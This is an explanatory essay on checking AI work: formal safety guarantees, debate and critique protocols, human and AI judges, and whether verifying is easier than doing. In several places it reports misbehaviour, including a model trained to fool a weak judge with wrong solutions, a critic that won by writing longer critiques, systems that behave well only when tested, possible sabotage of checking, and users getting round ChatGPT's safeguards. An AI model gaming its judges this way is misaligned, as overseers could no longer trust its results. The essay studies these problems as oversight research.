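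The verifier proves from the code that the software never gives a dose with d above 2. So if the concentration is at most 20 now, in an hour it will be at most 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20. A new patient starts at zero, so the concentration can never pass the limit, and people can rely on this without knowing how the software chooses a dose.

A patient with failing kidneys might clear only 5% of the drug in an hour. If the pump gives this patient its largest dose every time, the concentration climbs towards 2 / 0.05, or 40, which is twice the limit. This can happen even though the proof contains no error, because the world model is wrong about this patient.

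Dalrymple and colleagues would include doubts of this kind in the guarantee. If the model is wrong in any given hour with a probability of at most ε, the concentration stays within the limit for n hours with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this minimum is 99.8% for a day and 93% for thirty days. The hospital would still have to find a defensible value for ε. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that allows a set of possible human actions, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under all of them. The staff did something similar when they allowed any value of k from 0.1 upwards.

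Each component can be weak or strong. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
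| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think the strongest verifier is usually unnecessary. A short program, such as Lean's kernel, can check a proof, so people need to understand that program but don't have to read the AI system or even the proof. But they want people to be able to understand the world model, because someone has to judge whether it is true.

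Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers developed a deeper theory of structures. The bridge example supports relying on human understanding at least as strongly, since engineers made bridges safer by learning why they stand up.

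It is uncertain how far the method extends. Its proponents think it could soon be used to translate computer code. They also propose a medical adviser, but that would require a mathematical model of the human body and its surroundings, whereas the pump needed one equation.

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British body. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The programme has since narrowed. In late 2025 it moved effort from its machine-learning strand to the mathematical tools themselves, and it has since turned its applied work mainly towards cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA still wants to build a mathematical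 assurance toolkit for AI, and names microelectronics as another likely early use. A further call for proposals ran from 4 September to 31 October 2026, and ARIA expected to fund a small number of projects from it.

Engineers can often say exactly what software and chips should do, so these are sensible places to start, but they are very different from medical advice. Dalrymple himself warned in January 2026 that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time (Storyboard18, *World running out of time for AI safety*, 2026). He thought controlling and limiting the harm was more realistic.

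### More changes than anyone can read

Verified results are also attractive for work that people could understand if they had time. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. To see every line once, that engineer would have had to read more than a line a second for ten hours a day. Nobody can understand code at that rate, so approval has to rest on what the new program does when it runs.

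A port is a favourable case because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Judging a port requires knowing which behaviour the tests compared, who wrote the tests, and whether anyone also checked for security holes. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a more demanding check. The specification would require the translated program to be equivalent to the original and free of named classes of vulnerability, and the world model would state which inputs are possible and what an attacker can do.

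Most changes to software have no older program to match. They have to fit decisions that people made earlier, often for reasons that the code doesn't record. Gholinejad models what happens when those records go out of date. An AI agent makes r changes a week, and each relies on k recorded facts about the project. Each fact has a probability s of being stale, which means that its source has changed since anyone last checked it. Reviewers can read c changes a week, and when they read a change that relies on a stale fact, they catch it with probability q. The number of such changes that get past them is

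r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × [1 − q × min(1, c/r)]

Gholinejad assumes, for illustration, that each change relies on five facts, that each fact has a 5% chance of being stale, and that a reader has an 80% chance of catching the problem. A change that relies on a stale fact is at risk of being wrong, though the fact may still be true. If reviewers can read 100 changes a week and the agent makes 100, about 4.5 at-risk changes get through. If the agent makes 400, about 72 get through, so quadrupling the agent's output multiplies the number missed by sixteen. An automatic check on all 400 that caught 90% of the at-risk changes would miss about nine. None of these figures are measurements.

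Gholinejad proposes that people verify a project's decisions and contracts, and that machines check every change against them. A contract here is a written agreement about how two parts of a system exchange data. Suppose an agent switches one program from reporting times in seconds to reporting them in milliseconds and updates that program's tests, which then pass. A second program still reads the numbers as seconds, so it gets all the times wrong by a factor of a thousand. If people have approved a contract that specifies seconds, an automatic check can stop the change. Contracts are short, stable and far fewer than the changes, so people can review them.

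The proposal is attractive but has no evidence of success yet. Gholinejad labels the central claim as opinion and reports no measured effect for OSTEON, the tool he built around it. In practice, one person developed OSTEON's own code, and that person never used its decision records. In the first release, an AI agent reviews changes by following a written procedure, so the review is less mechanical than the proposal suggests. People may also still face a large volume of checking, because someone may have to confirm that facts still hold whenever their source changes, and sources change more often as agents work faster.

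The written records of software projects are often already inaccurate. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that nearly half contained a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that named locations in the repository, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on how he counted. Not all of these are mistakes, since some may refer to files that the software creates later. But a machine that checks changes against an outdated record will approve changes that agree with that record.

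### What the position has to assume

Relying on verified results requires a complete specification. The pump's specification is clearly incomplete, because a pump that never delivered any drug would satisfy it. The hospital would have to add a minimum concentration, and then whatever else matters to the patient.

The AI system being checked must also be unable to manipulate the result. The proof about the pump is useless if the system that wrote the software could also edit the limit of 20. Tests can fail more subtly, since a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during it.

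The assumption that future cases will resemble past ones can fail when a system moves to a new place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was successful in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm's reliability may depend on where it is used. A formal proof still depends on an assumption about future cases, which for the pump is that every patient clears at least a tenth of the drug each hour.

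In response to this worry, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Their reply is strong when the relevant facts are known. A kidney specialist who has never seen the pump's software can read the assumption that k is at least 0.1 and say which patients it leaves out.

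## The case for checking with the help of other AI systems

The kidney specialist can judge the pump's proof because somebody stated its crucial assumption in one line. Most work by AI that outperforms people doesn't include such a line. Supporters of assisted checking want other AI systems to find the point that determines whether a result is correct. A person would then have to follow only that point, provided that the systems have an incentive to pick the right one.

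*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to play a two-player debate game. Both players receive a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which player gave the most true and useful information. One player's gain is the other's loss, which is meant to give each a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

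### How a long argument narrows to one claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a change to a large program. One AI system, the coder, writes the change, and a second, the reviewer, is rewarded for convincing the judge that the change is faulty. At the hospital, such a debate might begin with the coder claiming that the new dose calculator gives the right dose for every patient.

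The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value for a baby who weighs three kilograms. The coder traces the function through that case and defends the value. The reviewer now disputes only one step, in which the function rounds the dose using a library, a collection of ready-made code. The reviewer claims that the library rounds down, and the coder quotes the library's documentation to show that it rounds up. The reviewer answers that the documentation describes version 3 and the hospital's computers run version 2. A technician can look up the version number in a minute and decide the debate without reading the program.

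If the computers run version 3, he has learned only that this objection fails. He treats the whole program as sound because he assumes the reviewer chose its best objection. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice can't judge a strong player's individual moves, but can count the score after two strong players finish a game, and the result is evidence about all the moves.

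The judge also has to avoid deciding too early. In another of their examples, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. Bali sounds better than Alaska until one system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The other then mentions an express passport service that takes two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any of these statements. The debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

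### What a judge with little time can decide

Irving and colleagues support the idea with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can decide the problems in a class called P. If an AI system may offer a solution x for H to check, H can decide the problems in NP. In a short debate, Alice offers x and Bob looks for an objection y, and Alice can win if

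there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length and both sides play optimally, H can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains far more than NP, but nobody has proved it.

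Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can manage. There are 78,498 primes up to one million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499. The judge asks her to divide her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she gives 41,538 and 36,961. The second number is one too high, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice divides that count too, and Bob again points to the half with the error. After at most 20 divisions, Alice is committed to calling a single number prime, say 707,309. The judge can check that it equals 701 × 1,009. He has done some addition and tested one number out of a million. A range a million times longer would take only about 20 more rounds.

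Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, which no trained system does. It also assumes that the judge never misjudges the last, narrow claim, but the technician may misread the version number. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

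### Critiques and smaller questions

An overseer can also ask for a critique without a full debate. For example, the hospital can have a second AI system look for faults in the dose calculator. This critique may be wrong, so a third system can criticise it, and so on until the overseer can judge what remains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote text that was harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

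Decomposition divides the work instead. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, a proposal from Ought in which a person breaks a hard task into parts that each take a manageable time. Iterated amplification turns this into a training method by combining answers to easier questions into a training signal for a harder one, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains. For the dose calculator, one assistant might check the kidney formula and another the unit conversion. The pharmacist would need answers about every part and would also have to check that the parts work together correctly. A debate would take much less of her time because it follows only the branch that the two sides dispute.

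### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could win the argument about primes because he always knew which half contained the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which he doesn't know where the error is. It involves a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time.

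Alice claims the number is prime anyway. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range but can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice divides the range he picks into ten more, and they continue until they reach a single number, which probably isn't a factor. The judge then declares Alice the winner, although both debaters knew her claim was false.

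This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also arose outside number theory, in earlier experiments with debate. An AI system could defend a bad drug with an argument of a hundred plausible steps, one of them false, and an honest opponent might be unable to tell which.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one reply, a set of rules under which the debater with the correct answer can expect the larger reward even if its computing time is limited and its opponent has far more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, whereas before they could start with a summary and expand only the disputed part. The coder at the hospital would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in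 advance. The guarantee therefore covers only tasks for which such an argument exists and is short enough for an AI system to write.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep the shorter debates. In their version, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. The subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to a hundredth, so she can't benefit from a flaw that she can't find herself.

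They prove two things about this game. Against any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep her average reward low with computing effort comparable to hers. The bound on that effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so every extra subclaim multiplies it by about eight and Alice has to divide her argument into few parts. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, on two conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable:

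P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest probability that any single subclaim is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict holds until a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with ten necessary steps has ρ = 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the division into subclaims. At a depth of three, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument.

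The method therefore suits questions that a lot of independent evidence can settle, but is a poor fit for delicate proofs, which one bad step can ruin. If the only honest argument is unstable, the prover loses and the judge rejects a true claim, which is safer than accepting a false one. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and fixed the error.

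### When people judge the debates

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, often the wrong one. An early test, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. But quoting a hidden passage supplies the judge with evidence, which is easier than explaining a difficult argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI judges and added tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and coding. On these tasks, the judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone.

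Two newer experiments used human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. It used little-known scientific and technical subjects and was designed so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject.

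| Experiment | Help the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when the adviser argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, the judges kept the right answer in only about half the sessions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises another risk, that human judges may defer to a system because they believe it knows more than they do.

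The gains from debate are still small for a method that might have to catch dangerous errors. Carro and colleagues' individual judges chose between two answers and ended less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing. Their confidence helped to show which verdicts to trust. When judges reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate, about three quarters of their judgments were right, but these were only 28% of the total. Debaters can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that slanted arguments moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

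### When AI judges the debates

A company that trains a model needs far more verdicts than people can give, so it would probably use a weaker AI system as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one such judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of another, the small open model Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming problems or abstract puzzles and a weaker model judge whether the solution was right, in some runs with a critic's opinion. The critic clearly improved the judging in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairings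 are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may give most of the benefit with less computation.

These experiments used models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model wrote a solution, a copy of it wrote a critique, and the judge then gave eight independent verdicts. If six favoured the solution, for example, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure progress.

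Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge could distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate thus recovered about 45% of the difference between having no critic and rewarding correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which mattered more because nobody could tell when to stop training on a task without known answers.

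The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stops a critic from explaining a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers impose a restriction of this kind.

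### Combining human and AI judgement

Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind researchers' term for using AI to extend people's ability to supervise AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue that it should make use of the fact that people and AI systems make different mistakes. They tested this on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

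The checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and human raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the web pages and quotations the checker had found, but not its conclusion. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, as in a one-round debate, didn't help. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations stopped helping too.

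Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI checkers become better than people overall. People may still notice some errors the checkers miss, and the values AI systems are supposed to serve come from people. An AI checker might also sabotage the checking, so someone else must be able to supervise it. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but the experiment tested only the first, on facts an ordinary person could look up.

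Gains have been harder to find elsewhere. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the items, which left little room for improvement.

### Helpers with the same blind spots

The main objection to assisted checking is that the AI helpers may miss whatever the original system missed. In many debate experiments, both debaters are copies of one model. If that model did not learn in training that a drug is dangerous for premature babies, neither copy will mention the danger, and a pharmacist judging the debate may take their silence as a sign that the drug is safe.

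Using a different company's model as the checker helps less than one might hope, because the two models can make the same mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. The errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between human and AI errors, so people were the more independent check.

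But AI help seemed to make people less independent. On questions that the Claude model got wrong, groups of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who saw three candidate answers from a Claude model were right only 20.6%. Shi and colleagues didn't design this comparison to establish cause and effect, but the result is a bad sign for a method meant to help people catch AI errors. Choosing between separate human and AI answers didn't solve the problem either. Someone who always knew which to trust would have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the Claude model alone. But the best methods that Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse, on average, than simply using the more accurate source.

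A supporter of debate can reply that a copy of the system is well placed to expose dishonesty, even if it shares the system's ignorance. Christiano's informed overseer needed to know what the system had learned about its own proposal, and a copy has learned the same things. If the coder hides a fault it has detected, the reviewer can probably detect it too, and is rewarded for reporting it. This is a good reply to the worry about deception, but tests, trials and people with other sources of knowledge are still needed to find faults that neither copy can detect.

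Another reply is to use more varied helpers. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before giving their verdicts. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed models from several companies and gave them different personas. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be due to chance, and judges in the minority often abandoned correct answers.

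Elasky and colleagues suggest testing the helpers before relying on them, by measuring whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The hospital could do this with old programs whose faults it already knows. It would learn less about the kinds of fault that no person has ever found, which are the ones it most needs help with.

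## Whether checking is easier than doing

Anyone who accepts work because it passes a check, or who asks a second AI system to help judge it, assumes that checking is easier than doing. For some tasks the difference is enormous. A person looking for the two primes whose product is 8,633 needs 24 divisions to reach 89 if they try the primes in order. Someone who already has the answer, 89 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two primes with a thousand digits each. A computer can check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this.

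Verifying a filled-in sudoku takes 27 short checks, one for each row, column and box, plus a comparison with the numbers printed at the start. Solving the puzzle may mean trying many numbers that turn out not to fit.

Other tasks are no easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but researchers would need years to find out whether it was good for people.

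Long-term economic policy is even harder to check. Suppose an AI system recommends that a country raise its retirement age to 70 over thirty years. Economists can check the proposal's arithmetic, but the policy's results will come too late to help with the decision. Even then, nobody will know how the country would have done without the change.

### Wei's verifier's law

Wei argues that these differences determine what AI learns to do. According to his 2025 "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size, the kind of problem that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks, has tackled. The hexagon problem meets all five of his conditions, while the retirement proposal meets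 almost none.

| Wei's condition | Packing hexagons | Raising the retirement age |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon | No, people value income and leisure differently |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes decades |
| People can check many solutions at once | Yes | No, a country can try only one |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, size is the goal itself | No, wars and recessions also affect the result |
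| It is easy to rank solutions | Yes, by size | Only once people agree what to measure |

People can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics competition or a thorough set of test cases for code. The hospital's 20,000 prescriptions serve the same purpose for the dose calculator, though pharmacists had to confirm them first.

As evidence for the law, Wei says that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones met the first four conditions. But he also says that benchmarks that fail those conditions would struggle to become popular, so this record is little evidence of how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. The law is also about how easily AI can learn a task, while an overseer needs to know whether the result is good. She depends most on the condition that the check tracks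 quality, because a system trained on a quick but inaccurate check will learn to pass the check.

### One fault or no faults

Jan Leike works at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluation is easier than generation for many important tasks, including alignment research. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a language model that writes an entire codebase. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is real.

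To approve the program, though, someone has to believe that it contains no serious bug. The two claims differ in form:

- The program is faulty: there is an input x on which it fails.
- The program is sound: for every input x, it works.

One example can prove that something exists, but no single example can prove that it doesn't. A function that takes one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, so trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A proof can sometimes cover every input at once. Without a proof, people have to trust that they checked the right cases. Nobody has proved that AES, a widely used encryption method, is secure. Cryptographers trust it because they have spent decades learning which attacks to try, and it has withstood them.

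The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks that much of the appeal of Leike's principle comes from a biased choice of examples. Factoring and sudoku belong to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are by definition easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

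Paul Christiano replies that an overseer doesn't need to judge every possible program. She can send back any she can't judge and ask for one that obviously halts. This is a good answer when an obvious solution exists. The hospital could demand a dose calculator its staff can read, but the current one is already readable and is too slow.

Wentworth also argues that ordinary products have flaws their buyers never detect. A buyer can tell at once whether a keyboard types, but may take years to learn that it is bad for her wrists. Defenders of Leike's principle answer that noticing the flaw could still be easier than designing a better keyboard. They are right, and the comparison matters to someone deciding whether to do a job herself or delegate it. But to judge whether a dangerous piece of work is safe, she needs a check she can rely on, however difficult the work was to produce.

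### Answers made to look good

A person can be good at recognising good answers and still accept many bad ones. Scientists review a paper much faster than its authors wrote it, but nobody expects them to catch every mistake, and most authors aren't trying to fool them. Training that rewards an AI system for winning a reviewer's approval also rewards it for fooling the reviewer.

Wentworth makes this point with a counting argument. Consider all the ten-page documents that anyone could write. Suppose that 2^200 of them would convince an expert that they solve some research problem, and that 2^100 of these really do solve it. Then for a document chosen at random from the convincing ones,

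P(correct, given that it is convincing) = 2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100

The figures are only illustrative, but Wentworth expects the true ratio to be tiny too, because a correct document has to meet a complicated extra requirement. A system that searched only for convincing documents would almost never find a correct one.

Christiano objects that the counting argument applies equally to documents written by people. It would imply that almost everything a person writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad, which he considers only partly true. Wentworth answers that human authors can see how they reached their conclusions and have reasons to trust that process. So the counting argument shows that persuasiveness alone is a poor filter, but it doesn't show how often an AI system would produce persuasive nonsense, which depends on what else its training selected for.

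Christiano agrees that fooling a judge is easier than doing good work if the judge looks only briefly. He thinks fooling the judge quickly becomes harder, relative to doing good work, when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics. His evidence is a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries he looked at, a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out. Wentworth isn't reassured, because people would probably fail to notice the examples they couldn't recognise. Christiano has a strong reply for software, where anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. There may be no such way to demonstrate a flaw in a theory of how to make AI safe.

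Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, raises a similar problem about training. People can train a system to solve a problem if they can tell whether it has been solved, but if they can't, he expects training to produce a system that exploits the flaws in their judgement. In his example, a foundation wrongly believes that powerful AI is decades away and runs an essay contest to discover its mistakes. The judges keep giving the prize to essays that reassure them, so an AI system trained on their verdicts would learn to be reassuring too.

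Leike accepts part of this. He thinks unaided people probably could not reject every bad alignment proposal, so he relies on AI critics to help catch the ones they would miss. He adds that wrongly rejecting a good proposal does little harm, because an AI system can produce more. Reviewers can therefore be very strict, but strictness only helps if they can detect what is wrong with the bad proposals.

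### Checking whether answers fit together

Even when nobody knows the right answer, an overseer can check whether a system's answers are consistent. Suppose the hospital asks an AI system how likely it is that an antibiotic will run short. The system answers 30% for the next year and, when asked separately, 20% for the next two years. A shortage in the first year is also a shortage within two years, so at least one figure is wrong. The pharmacist can see this without being able to forecast shortages herself. Other rules apply to any forecasts:

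P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Chess has rules of this kind too. If the two sides swap positions and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move has exactly the same prospects as before. In 2023, the computer scientists Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such rules to check a chess program that plays better than any person, and forecasts by the language model GPT-4. They found inconsistencies in both. The chess program sometimes gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions.

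An inconsistency proves that there is a mistake somewhere, but usually doesn't show which answer is wrong. Consistency checks are good at exposing erratic mistakes, but can miss a mistake that the system makes everywhere in the same way. For example, a dose calculator that doubles every dose still passes a check that the heavier of two similar patients gets more of the drug. Similarly, a forecaster with a false theory can obey every law of probability.

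### A limit on any checker that people trust

Some limits remain however good the checker is. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust the system if they assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons.
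- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs halt on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which receives a program P and a supposed record T of A's work on P. G first checks whether T is a genuine record of A certifying that P always halts. If not, G stops. If so, G runs P on the input (P, T) and gives a different output from P's.

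If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified that P halts. But A can never certify that G halts. If it did, there would be a genuine record T of the certification, and G's output on the input (G, T) would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. So anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove by this argument that G halts, even though A can't confirm it.

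Developers could train a new version of A to handle G, but the new version would have a G of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to the question of whether a program ever does something harmful, provided that A itself always halts and does nothing harmful. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, even if those probabilities can be off by up to 0.25.

This matters little to the hospital. The theorem guarantees only that each system will fail on some problem, and the problem in the proof is a strange program that refers to the system judging it. The same system might still correctly judge every dose calculator anyone ever writes. The theorem does rule out a checker that people trust, that never makes a mistake and that recognises all sound work that people could prove sound. Panigrahy and Sharan tentatively suggest that programs that call on the AI system judging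 them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general.

### Research on AI safety, done by AI

Developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. This research is a hard test of the premise that checking is easier than doing, because there is no agreed way to score some of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that experimental safety research is easier to evaluate than conceptual research. People can rerun an experiment, but when they evaluate an argument about how a far more capable system would behave, they may have little to go on except the argument itself.

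In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike lists areas where researchers can already measure progress. One is automated auditing, in which an AI system puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another system judges what the model did. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. Researchers who study oversight often measure how much of a performance gap a method closes, which was 45% in Google DeepMind's debate experiment.

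Anthropic's researchers did much worse on what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks". Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, is an example of fuzzy work because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably. The researchers devoted much of their 2025 work on scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Leike isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had known answers don't benefit from reasoning.

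He still expects automated research to work. He thinks people need only build a system that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They could read its work because the field is their own. If its taste were poor, it could try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments. He concedes that once systems are capable enough, people will no longer be able to read the work for many tasks, and he says that what to do then is an unsolved problem.

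A reader objects in a comment on the essay that people can't separate the fuzzy part of research from the rest. An AI system that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. If the whole field uses closely related models, the models may all make the same misjudgements, with no independent group to notice. Repeating an experiment would confirm its numbers but wouldn't reveal that it measured the wrong thing.

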